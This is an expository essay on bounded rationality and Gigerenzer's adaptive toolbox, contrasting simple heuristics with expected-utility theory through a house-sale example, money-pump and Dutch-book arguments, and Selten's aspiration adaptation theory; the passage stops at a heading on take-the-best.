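# Bounded Rationality and the Adaptive Toolbox: Simple Rules and Ideal Models of Rational Agents

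## What bounded rationality and the adaptive toolbox are

Bounded rationality is good decision-making by agents with limited information, time and computing power. The American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in 1955 to replace the all-knowing "economic man" of economic theory. From the 1990s the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed it into the theory of the adaptive toolbox. According to this theory, people often decide well by drawing on a stock of simple rules, each suited to particular circumstances. In the rival account, a rational agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The two camps disagree about both how people decide and what makes a decision good.

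### One house sale, two models

Simon's example was someone selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before she sees the next. Suppose she has an offer of $16,000 (in 1950s prices).

Treating her choice as a calculation starts with her beliefs. Before the offer came, she thought there was a 40% chance that the market was strong. She also thinks that an offer this good turns up in 60% of weeks in a strong market and 20% of weeks in a weak one, so the offer is evidence that the market is strong. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence equals its probability beforehand, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The probability that the market is strong is now (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2), or two thirds.

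Now she compares her options. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

Suppose for simplicity that utility is just dollars. If she expects the next offer to be $18,000 in a strong market and $13,000 in a weak one, waiting is worth about $16,333, so she should turn down the $16,000.

The other model is one line long: accept the first offer of $15,000 or more. She sells.

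So the models give different advice, and it isn't obvious which one to trust. The calculation uses more of what she believes, but it depends on five numbers that she more or less had to make up, and a modest error in one of them reverses the advice. If the strong-market offer would be $17,000 rather than $18,000, waiting is worth only about $15,667. The rule uses only one number and would give the same answer in either case.

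### What the axioms establish

The usual justification for the calculation comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 derived the expected-utility formula from conditions on preferences. The objects of preference are prospects, meaning lists of outcomes with a known probability for each. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, there are three axioms:

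- **Ordering.** For any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness). If it ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, it ranks P at least as high as R (transitivity).
- **The Archimedean axiom, or continuity.** If P ranks above Q and Q above R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q. This rules out outcomes that are infinitely better than others.
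- **Independence.** If P is at least as good as Q, then mixing the same third prospect into both, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking as it was.

According to the representation theorem, if a person's preferences obey all three axioms, she has a utility function such that she ranks P at least as high as Q exactly when P's expected utility is at least as high as Q's. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

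This theorem shows only that a certain description of the agent exists, though people often read more into it. It doesn't show that the agent calculates anything, since a seller could satisfy every axiom out of habit. It also doesn't show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. That needs a separate argument, and the best known is the money pump, in which a person with circular preferences pays for a series of trades that bring her back to where she began. Some of the axioms are more debatable than others. Many decision theorists have worked out systems without completeness, in which an agent can fail to rank two options, and the Stanford entry treats completeness more as a mathematical convenience than as a principle of rationality.

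Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage found conditions on preferences that imply both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024, *Simon's bounded rationality*). Nobody publishes odds on the housing market, but on Savage's approach the house seller's 40% can be her own degree of belief.

### Simon's proposal

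In his 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon spelled out what the classical account requires of a person making a choice. The person must be able to list every possible outcome of each option, put a value on each outcome, rank those values consistently, and know either which outcome will occur or how probable each one is. Simon claimed there was a "complete lack of evidence" that people facing choices of any complexity perform these computations, or even that they can. He was pointing to missing evidence rather than reporting a finding, and he was candid about this. He based his alternative on what he called "casual empiricism", and he allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than introspection suggests.

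In the alternative, the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory according to an aspiration level, rather than ranking them all. She looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and takes it. Simon soon named this procedure satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set level of acceptability.

Simon himself raised the obvious objection that a seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both prices are satisfactory. He replied that offers usually come one at a time, so the seller doesn't see both at once, and that a two-value scale may be a fair approximation if extra money matters less and less beyond some point. Both replies seem right, but they limit the proposal. If ten offers arrive together and reading them takes no effort, a seller who takes the first acceptable one may get less than the best offer.

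The aspiration level can change. In Giarlotta and Petralia's account of the model, a run of attractive bids just short of the seller's price may lead her to raise it, while a run of low bids may lead her to lower it. Simon also dropped the requirement that everything be measured on one scale. A seller may care about the price, the completion date and the buyer's reliability without being able to convert one into another, and set a minimum standard for each. The economist Reinhard Selten later built a theory on this idea, in which the decision-maker has an aspiration level for every goal and raises or lowers these levels depending on what turns out to be feasible.

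Simon's best illustration of how much work such a procedure can save comes from chess. In the middle game, sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon searched only for moves that led to clearly won positions, and he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two positions he tried. This was a small test, and he did not report the quality of the moves.

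All this concerns the chooser. Simon covered the environment in a promised sequel, published in 1956, and came to regard the two halves as inseparable. In 1990 he compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the actor's computing capacities as the other. A decision-maker also has to take limits on its own memory and running speed as given, so the boundary between environment and actor isn't simply the skin.

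An example from Todd and Gigerenzer's *Environments That Make Us Smart* (2007) shows why the environment matters. They report that 28% of Americans become potential organ donors, compared with 99.9% of French people. They suggest that most people in both countries follow the same rule, which is to stick with the default if there is one. In most American states people had to opt in to donation, while in France they had to opt out. This could explain the gap without any difference in national character or moral attitudes.

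### Three programmes under one name

Simon first used the phrase "bounded rationality" in 1957, not in the 1955 article. Others soon gave it their own meanings.

Economists mostly kept optimisation and added the cost of gathering information. In George Stigler's 1961 version, a person looking for a used car stops when the cost of looking further exceeds the expected benefit. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, object that this makes the buyer's problem harder, because to find the best stopping point she has to foresee what more searching would turn up, what it would cost and what she would miss in the meantime. The usual defence is Milton Friedman's, that people need only behave *as if* they had solved the problem. That works if the aim is to predict behaviour, but it doesn't describe how people decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,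 most researchers across disciplines still identify bounded rationality with some form of optimisation under constraints. Resource rationality, the study of the best use an agent can make of limited computing resources, is a recent, related approach.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman took a different approach in the 1970s. They compared people's judgements with probability theory and expected-utility theory, and catalogued the systematic departures. One example is base-rate neglect, where people ignore how common something is in general when judging how likely it is in a particular case. Researchers in this tradition came to use "bounded rationality" to refer to these errors. Todd and Gigerenzer criticize such studies for accepting as the norm the theories that Simon opposed. They also admit that some of Simon's early writing supports this use of the term. In 1957, for example,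 he wrote that people satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize".

Gigerenzer and Selten wanted a positive theory. They organised a Dahlem workshop in Berlin in 1999, and its papers came out as a book in 2001. The paperback, *Bounded Rationality* (Gigerenzer and Selten, 2002), presents the toolbox as a repertoire of fast and frugal rules for deciding under uncertainty. They reject both constrained optimisation and the study of fallacies as accounts of what Simon meant, and their rules mostly do without calculations of probability and utility. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) recalls introducing the term "ecological rationality" because the other two programmes had taken over Simon's term. He describes himself as a contestant, not an observer, and his history should be read with that in mind. Kahneman and Tversky thought the dispute was merely terminological. The Stanford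 entry disagrees, and I think it has the better case, because the programmes differ over which standard human judgement should meet. Words like "bias", which can mean either a neutral tendency or a fault, make that difference hard to see.

### Heuristics, the toolbox and fit

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information. In Gigerenzer's programme, the rule must also be precise enough to run as a computer program, unlike vaguer descriptions of mental shortcuts. Todd and Gigerenzer build each heuristic from a search rule (where to look, and in what order), a stopping rule (when to stop looking) and a decision rule (how to use what was found). For example, a house seller might consider offers as they arrive, stop at the first one of $15,000 or more, and accept it.

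Someone who doesn't know what price to aim for can use a rule called "try a dozen". She looks at the first twelve options without taking any, remembers the best, and then takes the next one that beats it. Todd and Gigerenzer say the rule performs close to optimally over a wide range of sequence lengths when the chooser knows nothing about the spread of values and can't go back to an earlier option. Other rules compare two options on several cues, which are pieces of information that help predict something one can't observe directly. Take-the-best relies on the most valid cue that tells the options apart, and tallying counts the cues in favour of each.

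The recognition heuristic is simpler still. A person using it to predict which of two tennis players will win picks the one they have heard of. Todd and Gigerenzer report that, for the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, predictions based on the pooled recognition of novices were right 72% of the time, against 69% for predictions based on the Wimbledon experts' ratings. Three points at one tournament is a small gap, and the more interesting result is that the novices did as well as the experts. They could do so because successful players get talked about. The rule doesn't help when fame has some other source. Most people have heard of Chernobyl, for example, but few of them infer from this that it is a large city.

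The adaptive toolbox is the set of these heuristics, together with their building blocks and the mental capacities they use, such as recognition memory. Ecological rationality is the fit between a decision rule and the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. So no heuristic is rational or irrational in itself, and a rule that works well for judgments about tennis players may work badly for judgments about cities.

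The theory still has to explain how a person with many tools picks the right one. In 2007, Todd and Gigerenzer called it an open question how people recognise which environment they are in and which heuristic suits it. Researchers who choose the environment after seeing the result can explain any success or failure by how well the heuristic fit the environment, so the idea can be tested only if they specify the favourable conditions in advance.

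### Three aims and two standards

People who argue about rationality often confuse three kinds of theory. A descriptive theory explains or predicts what people do. A prescriptive theory recommends what they should do, given their abilities. A normative theory supplies the standard for judging the result. The Stanford entry illustrates the distinction with arithmetic. Peano's axioms are the standard for correct arithmetic, but they don't describe how a child adds, and they would be poor advice for a child learning to add. Similarly, someone could accept expected utility as the standard for a good house sale and still advise the seller to satisfice.

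Writers use the labels "normative" and "prescriptive" inconsistently. Todd and Gigerenzer call the study of which environments suit which heuristics "normative", but by the Stanford entry's definitions it looks prescriptive, because it already assumes that getting the right answer is what counts.

The conflict is really over that assumption. The coherence standard is whether an agent's beliefs and preferences are consistent with one another. The accuracy standard is how often its judgements are correct, or how close they come. An agent can meet one and fail the other. A seller who is certain, against all the evidence, that prices will double next week may have perfectly consistent beliefs. Another seller may give probabilities that don't add up to one and still guess next month's prices well. According to the Stanford entry, meeting one standard may even make it harder to meet the other.

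Accuracy alone doesn't show which of two methods is better. If fewer than 3% of credit-card transactions are fraudulent, a program that labels every transaction legitimate will be right more than 97% of the time but will never detect any fraud. The better method also depends on what the judgement is for and how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

### Risk and uncertainty

In this literature, risk means that the chooser knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table. Uncertainty means that she doesn't, and Gigerenzer usually means the harder case in which she can't even list everything that might happen. Chess is hard for a different reason, called intractability. Its rules are fixed and nothing is hidden, but no person or computer can work out the best move by examining every line of play.

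Gigerenzer argues that uncertainty and intractability both make optimisation impossible, and therefore make expected-utility theory useless. He cites Savage, who, as Gigerenzer reads him, considered the theory normative only in "small worlds", where the agent knows every possible state and every consequence of its actions.

A Bayesian has a partial answer, which is that an agent who doesn't know the odds can use its own degrees of belief. But this doesn't help with outcomes the agent hasn't thought of. If it never occurs to the seller that the council might build a road past her garden, none of her probabilities covers it. She could reserve some probability for "something else", but she would then have to judge how good or bad that would be.

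Gigerenzer's conclusion also goes further than his premises support. Even if nobody can compute the best option, expected utility can still be a useful standard, because one can sometimes use it to compare two rules that people can follow. It helps more the closer the situation is to roulette, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known.

### Which evidence answers which question

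In *From bounded rationality to ecological rationality*, Gigerenzer (2024) assigns the study of the toolbox, which is descriptive, to observation and experiment. A well-designed experiment can show which rule people use, or at least which rules their choices exclude. It can't show on its own that they made a mistake, because the standard of correctness has to come from outside the experiment. Measurements of AI systems' consistency are limited in the same way, since they describe the systems' choices but don't show whether inconsistency does any harm.

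Gigerenzer proposes using mathematics and computer simulation to study when a heuristic works. Comparing rules on real data shows which of the tested rules predicted those data best, but not whether people use it. A proof gives conditions under which a rule must succeed, but someone still has to check whether a real environment meets them. Theories that account for the time and effort of thinking identify the best procedure given assumptions about how much of each is needed and available, so their advice is only as good as those assumptions. Field tests in medicine or investment come closest to showing whether adopting a simple rule improves results in practice, but success with heart patients is weak evidence that simple rules will work for investing in shares.

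None of this evidence can settle whether rationality requires consistency. That question needs an argument from principle, which can establish at most what a rational agent must avoid, not how often real people are harmed by failing to avoid it.

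## Arguments from principle: whether rational choice requires consistency

Defenders of the coherence standard usually argue for the axioms of expected utility by describing a series of deals. An inconsistent person finds each deal acceptable, but accepting them all leaves her with less than she would have had if she had refused them all.

### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets his version in 1955. A newly appointed professor could have any of three contracts:

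- **A:** full professor at $5,000
- **B:** associate professor at $5,500
- **C:** assistant professor at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot to give up for a title. She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

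Her preferences could come from a short, sensible-looking rule: take the job with the better title unless the other pays at least $1,000 more. So a heuristic can look sensible and still produce a cycle of preferences.

A professor who knows which trades are coming can escape this version. She sees that if she holds B, she will pay to get back to A. At the second trade she is therefore choosing between keeping C and ending up with A, $60 poorer. She keeps C, having paid $20 once for a contract she prefers to A.

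Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave contract A alone and close the matter. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A at no charge, and if she refuses that, C for A at no charge. She knows all this from the start. She would take C at the last stage, so at the second stage she is choosing between B and C, and would take B. Refusing to pay at the outset therefore means ending up with B, and she would rather have A and be $20 poorer. So she pays to keep A, though she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

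This version works even if the victim isn't short-sighted, but it depends on several other assumptions. The professor must be willing to trade and to pay at least a little to satisfy each preference, and her preferences must stay the same throughout. She must also judge each choice only by what she can still get, ignoring any plan she made earlier. If she can resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and then do it, the dean gets nothing. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) grants that nobody can exploit such a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, since it applies to single actions rather than whole plans. That may be right as philosophy, but in practice sticking to a plan still seems an easier way to avoid exploitation than rebuilding one's preferences.

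The pump also assumes that she can compare the contracts. Suppose a house seller can't rank a high offer from a slow buyer against a lower offer from a quick one, and adding $50 to either offer wouldn't settle it. She might swap the first offer for the second, and then swap back for the first offer less $50. Neither swap goes against a preference, yet she has lost $50. But she doesn't have to make the second swap, and she can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up. Gustafsson still concludes that incomplete preferences are irrational, but he relies on the extra principle that an irrational sequence of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. This case is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences. For the continuity axiom, he finds only something that is almost a money pump.

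Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out another gap, which is that the classic money pump works only against cycles of strict preference, while transitivity also forbids other patterns. For example, someone might be indifferent between one and two lumps of sugar, and between two and three, but not between one and three. Extending the argument to these cases requires further premises about how to choose between lotteries.

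### The Dutch book

The corresponding argument about beliefs uses bets. Suppose the house seller is 51% confident that the council will build a road past her garden, and also 51% confident that it won't. If her confidence fixes the price she will pay, she will give 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the road goes ahead, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.02. Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses two cents whatever the council does. (The figures come from a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement on Dutch books.)

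Less obvious inconsistencies lead to the same result. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to a road, 30% to a railway, and 50% to one or the other, though the council can't build both. The bookmaker sells her the first two tickets for 60 cents together and buys the third from her for 50. If the council builds either, she collects $1 and pays out $1. If it builds neither, no more money changes hands. She loses ten cents in every case.

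The Dutch book theorem generalises this to any set of betting prices that violates the axioms of probability. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. Without this result, consistent prices might also expose a bettor to a guaranteed loss.

The step from the theorem to a rule about beliefs is harder, because it assumes that a person with 51% confidence in something will take either side of a bet at 51 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that she may refuse to bet, or never meet a clever bookmaker. A generous bookmaker could also buy both tickets from her for $1.02, giving her a certain gain of two cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek called such a set of bets a "Czech book", and asked why the possible loss should count against inconsistency if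 the possible gain doesn't count in its favour. His solution is that people should accept bets that look better than fair as well as bets that look exactly fair. A consistent person would then also take $1.02 now in return for paying $1 later, so inconsistency gives no advantage in finding sure gains but still exposes a person to sure losses.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who started this line of argument, both took the fault to be a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the seller is making a mistake by pricing the same thing at both $1 and $1.02, even if nobody ever bets with her, and the bookmaker only exposes it.

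### Why free information shouldn't hurt

Consistency also has a more constructive argument on its side. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to lose by looking at free information before choosing. The house seller from the first example gave the strong market a probability of two thirds, so waiting was worth about $16,333 against the $16,000 in hand. Suppose that a perfectly reliable market report arrives while the offer is still open. With probability two thirds it will tell her that the market is strong, and she will wait for $18,000. Otherwise she will take the $16,000. Before reading it, her prospects are worth

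⅔ × $18,000 + ⅓ × $16,000 ≈ $17,333,

which is $1,000 more than if she decides now. A less reliable report would be worth less. One that could never change her mind would be worth nothing, but it couldn't be worth less than nothing. In general, where e is a possible piece of evidence and a is an option,

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e).

Someone who reads the report before choosing can pick the best option for each piece of evidence it might contain, instead of one option for all of them. She can still pick the option she would have chosen without reading it, so she can't expect to do worse by reading it.

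Good's principle, that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by using free information, has several exceptions. It therefore counts less against heuristics, which ignore information on purpose, than it first seems to. The information has to be free in every sense, including the time needed to read and use it. Having it must not be unpleasant, as it may be for someone offered a genetic test for an untreatable disease. Other people must not react to the agent's having it. For example, a buyer who hears that a seller has commissioned a private survey of her house may take her eagerness to sell as a sign that the roof is bad. Agents who reject the independence axiom, or who describe their uncertainty by a range of probabilities rather than one number, may also prefer not to look.

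For the dispute over heuristics, though, the theorem's main limit is that the seller calculates the benefit with her own probabilities. If she trusts a badly biased report, reading it can cost her money, and the theorem still holds because it concerns only the gain she expected. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a forecasting method with more cues will forecast better.

### Small worlds and remote digits

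Savage explained the limits of his theory with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" means planning ahead for every contingency, and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving some of the planning until later. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that looking before leaping is always feasible in a small world, whereas a large world includes contingencies that nobody can plan for in advance. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son quotes his father's remark that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" or play chess by the "look before you leap" principle.

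So anyone who uses the theory has to narrow the possibilities first, as the seller did by considering only a strong market and a weak one. The theorem doesn't help her decide what to leave out. But having too many possibilities to consider doesn't justify inconsistency about the ones she has considered. The professor with circular preferences has the same problem no matter how many unexpected things could happen at the university.

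Savage found a second difficulty, which arises even when the question is well defined. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. If she has no time to calculate it, giving each digit from 0 to 9 a 10% chance seems reasonable. But the right digit follows logically from what she already knows about π, and the axioms require her to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows, a requirement called logical omniscience. To comply, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but couldn't prove it.

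The example is also a problem for the Dutch book argument. A bookmaker who has computed the digit could buy a $1 ticket on it from her for ten cents and be certain of making 90 cents. But Gustafsson excludes exploiters who know more than their victims, since losing to a better-informed opponent needn't be a sign of irrationality. If the same restriction applies to bets, the argument supports only the parts of the axioms that she could be expected to notice herself breaking.

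Philosophers have proposed several ways to handle the problem of logical omniscience. I. J. Good suggested treating the agent's uncertainty as being about what a knowledgeable accomplice has in mind. This makes the probabilities legitimate but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, replaces the original question with a different one. De Finetti proposed allowing only events that someone could check by a finite procedure. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept omniscience as the ideal and introduced a measure of how far an agent falls short of it. Their proposal seems the most useful for people, because an error of two cents in the dollar is a smaller fault than an error of fifty.

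Selten thought that no repair of this kind went far enough. In his lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011), he argued that human beings can't be Bayesian decision-makers because checking a body of preferences or probabilities for consistency is an NP-complete task. Nobody has found a method for solving NP-complete problems that stays fast on every case as the cases get bigger. Checking beliefs in pairs would be slow but feasible. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig imagine a person with 3,000 beliefs about her acquaintances, which makes 4,498,500 pairs. At a second per pair, checking them would take about 156 eight-hour days. But beliefs can agree in pairs and still conflict as a group, as these three do: "the bank will lend", "if the bank lends, the buyer will complete" and "the buyer won't complete". The philosopher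 Christopher Cherniak considered a person with just 140 independent beliefs, which can be true or false in about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations.

This rules out any duty to check everything, but consistency could still be valuable, and a person could be consistent without being able to verify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* sets out the usual defence, which compares ideal agents to frictionless planes in physics. On this view, real people should get as close to the ideal as they can, and an adult who checks more of her beliefs than a child does is to that extent more rational. But the comparison is imperfect, because physicists go on to put the friction back in, whereas many philosophers treat the ideal as the final theory.

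### What inconsistency costs

Arkes and colleagues asked how often inconsistency does harm in practice. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive choice, none of which documented anyone repeatedly losing money through circular preferences.

In a preference reversal, a person may prefer to play lottery ticket A rather than B, yet put a selling price of $3 on A and $5 on B. Suppose she starts with $2 and pays $5 for B, going $3 into debt. She then swaps B for A, which she would rather play, and sells A for $3. She has no ticket and no money left. A review of 1,036 articles found only four that tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost money as a result. In one experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of such trades. In another, one group's reversals fell from 55 to one after three transactions. In the earliest of the four studies,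 however, from 1985, the average cost of a reversal fell by 39% but the number of reversals didn't fall.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence of costs doesn't show that there are none, and only four of the 1,036 studies looked for costs. Those four also support their case less than they first appear to. Participants lost money at first, and most of them then dropped the inconsistency, which suggests that they saw it as a mistake. Learning of this kind requires quick and repeated losses, and someone who sells two houses in her life gets little practice. In an experiment by Graham Loomes and colleagues that used real money but in which nobody exploited the participants, reversals didn't become rarer over six rounds.

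Inconsistency may also harm people other than the decision-maker. Arkes and colleagues describe a study in which legal professionals read realistic rape case files with DNA evidence. When the statistics were presented as conditional probabilities, 45% found the defendant guilty, compared with 32% when equivalent information was presented as counts of people. Arkes and colleagues use the study to show that consistent presentation matters for equal treatment under the law. But in a real trial, this inconsistency could also seriously harm defendants, and a search for decision-makers who made themselves poorer would miss that harm.

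Two further studies compared consistency with success. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about screening for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates fitted together under Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In a larger experiment by Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson, with more than 800 participants, those who violated expected utility and consistency over time earned more on average. These correlations from two settings are good evidence against using consistency as a proxy for good judgement, but only weak evidence that becoming more consistent would not help a person.

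### Consistent about what?

Arkes and colleagues also claim that successful behaviour can be inconsistent. One of their examples, from the economist Amartya Sen, is a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket but takes an apple when there are two. Adding an apple reverses his choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks a standard consistency condition, but nobody would call him irrational.

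Their other main example comes from a model of foraging by Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer. An animal spends one unit of energy per period and dies if its reserves reach zero. It chooses between feeding sites, each of which may yield two units:

| Site | Chance of food | Chance of death from a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.00001 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.00001 |

When its reserves are in a middle range, an animal maximises its survival by choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C. This cycle makes sense if the sites will still be there tomorrow. An animal with access to C can stay safe at A for now, because it can rebuild its reserves quickly if they run low. An animal whose only alternative is B has a poorer fallback, so it has to start building reserves earlier.

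Defenders of the axioms can reply that neither case involves inconsistent preferences. The guest prefers an apple to nothing, but would rather take nothing than be rude. The animal consistently maximises one quantity, its chance of survival. On this view, "A with C nearby" and "A with B nearby" are different options. The Stanford entry similarly treats many supposed counterexamples to transitivity as misapplications of the axiom.

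The reply works, but it needs a limit on which differences count. If any difference in circumstances can make two options distinct, no pattern of choices can violate the axioms. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. Applying this test requires already knowing which differences a person may reasonably care about. This concedes Sen's point that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing the goals and values behind them.

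### Selten's firm with three goals

Selten first published aspiration adaptation theory, his procedure for handling several goals, with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. He saw bounded rationality as the study of "non-optimising behaviour", so the procedure doesn't approximate a hidden optimum.

Suppose a firm cares about its annual profit, its market share and the quality rating of its product, but can't say how much profit a point of quality is worth. It sets a target for each goal on a scale with fixed steps of $1 million for profit, five percentage points for market share and one point out of ten for quality. The three targets together are its aspiration level. The managers don't know in advance which combinations are possible, but they can ask their departments about any particular one. They also rank the goals by which one they would most like to improve next. This ranking, called the urgency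 order, can change as the targets change.

The firm starts with targets of $4 million, 20% and 6, which it knows it can meet. It then raises one target at a time:

| Target the firm tries to raise | Feasible? | Targets afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Profit to $5m (most urgent) | Yes | $5m, 20%, 6 |
| Market share to 25% (now most urgent) | Yes | $5m, 25%, 6 |
| Profit to $6m (most urgent again) | No | $5m, 25%, 6 |
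| Quality to 7 (next most urgent) | Yes | $5m, 25%, 7 |
| Profit to $6m, share to 30%, quality to 8, each in turn | No | $5m, 25%, 7 |

When the firm can't raise any target by a step, it stops and carries out the plan. If last year's targets are no longer possible, the firm first lowers its target for one goal, which Selten calls the retreat variable, a step at a time until it reaches a feasible combination. It then tries to raise its targets again.

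The firm never asks whether $4 million, 30% and 8 would have been better, and it couldn't answer, because its goals can't be combined into a single measure. Its final plan therefore depends on where it started and on what seemed urgent along the way, so two identical firms could settle on different plans. Upward steps can't bring the firm back to where it began, because each one improves one target and worsens none. So although an economist might call its choice arbitrary, its preferences are incomplete rather than cyclic, and the money-pump argument is weakest against incomplete preferences.

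Decision makers can treat risk as another goal. In one of Selten's experiments, participants ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Some participants could set a target for the worst default rates the institution should survive, without estimating the probability of a crisis. Participants who set goals kept their exposure to a crisis fairly level, while those who could only set the investments directly took more and more risk as periods passed without a crisis.

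In a second experiment, participants ran a monopoly for 50 periods. In both experiments, participants used more than one goal over 90% of the time and mostly adjusted their targets one at a time, as the theory predicts. The software helped by prompting them for targets and correctly showing which ones were feasible. The best performer in the monopoly earned more than 94% of the maximum possible profit. Selten could give that figure only because he had calculated the optimum, so even he used optimisation to judge a procedure that doesn't optimise.

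### What the accuracy standard borrows

Critics of coherence also rely on some consistency. Take-the-best needs a fixed order of cues, from most to least valid. If the order is fixed and any difference on a cue counts, the rule ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, and its choices never form a circle. Circles can appear when small differences don't count, as in the professor's rule about salaries. According to the Stanford entry, Horacio Arló-Costa and Arthur Paul Pedersen showed that dictionary-type rules have a numerical representation if one gives up the Archimedean axiom, because no amount of a lower cue can outweigh a higher one. So even a fast and frugal rule may need only one axiom removed. Rejecting expected utility doesn't require rejecting all its axioms, and other theorists drop only independence to describe how people respond to risk.

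Tversky and Kahneman, whom Gigerenzer criticises, do not treat consistency as sufficient either. They wrote in 1974 that for judged probabilities "internal consistency is not enough".

An accuracy standard needs a rule for scoring errors, and the choice of rule can make coherence matter again. One common rule adds up the squared distances from the truth, with lower scores better. Under it, the seller's 51% for the road and 51% against score 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002 whatever happens, while 50% and 50% would score exactly 0.5, so the consistent pair is guaranteed to be more accurate. De Finetti proved a general result of this kind, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce built on it to argue for the probability axioms. But if the rule adds up plain distances instead of squares, both pairs score exactly 1 and consistency makes no difference.

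Even with squared distances, the result guarantees only that *some* consistent beliefs are better than hers. If she makes her beliefs consistent by moving to 90% and 10%, and the council then drops the road, her score worsens from 0.5002 to 1.62. This helps to explain how the economists in the screening study could be consistent and wrong. Completely accurate estimates must be consistent, because the true frequencies are, but making inaccurate estimates consistent may make them more or less accurate.

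The score also has to reflect the judgement's purpose, as the credit-card fraud example showed. Once researchers have settled that purpose and given every rule an average score, their ranking of the rules is complete and transitive, even if the choices a rule produces are not.

### What a consistency theorem can establish

Philosophers disagree about how much of this dispute is real. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) discusses Kenneth Hammond's claim that verdicts on human competence depend on which of the two standards a researcher picks. Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued in 2002 that the core claims of the two research programmes are compatible once the rhetoric is removed. That is plausible for the claims about how people think, but it leaves open which standard to use when the two conflict. Replying to Gigerenzer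 in 2000, Peter Vranas argued that statistical norms apply to judgements about single events, such as whether a particular house will sell. He also read Gigerenzer as objecting that psychologists had assumed such norms without argument, rather than as denying that any exist.

In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), David Thorstad evaluates the process of forming beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves, and judges it largely by its consequences. This approach fits the evidence well. A method of thinking can be worth using even though it sometimes produces inconsistent beliefs, if a more careful method would take too long or lead to other errors.

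The two kinds of argument mostly address different questions. Gustafsson states that he isn't trying to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects, and that it makes no difference how rarely money pumps occur. He needs only a possible case, because he thinks a person's rationality shouldn't depend on which situations she happens to meet. Finding no victims in 107 articles therefore doesn't refute him. His argument also gives no reason to expect that inconsistent people do badly in life, which many psychologists and economists had assumed.

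If its premises hold, a consistency theorem shows that a person must change at least one of her preferences or beliefs, but not which one. The professor could break her cycle by deciding that she doesn't want C more than A, or that a title isn't worth $500. Either change would protect her from the dean, but they lead to different jobs, so she has to know what she wants from the job to choose between them.

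## Computer contests between simple rules and statistical models

In the mid-1990s Gigerenzer and the psychologist Daniel Goldstein used a computer to compare the accuracy of decision rules by applying them to the same questions and counting the right answers. One question was whether Essen or Bremen has more inhabitants. The rules did not have access to the cities' populations and used only cues, such as whether a city had a football team in the top German league.

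### Take-the-best and tallying, step by step

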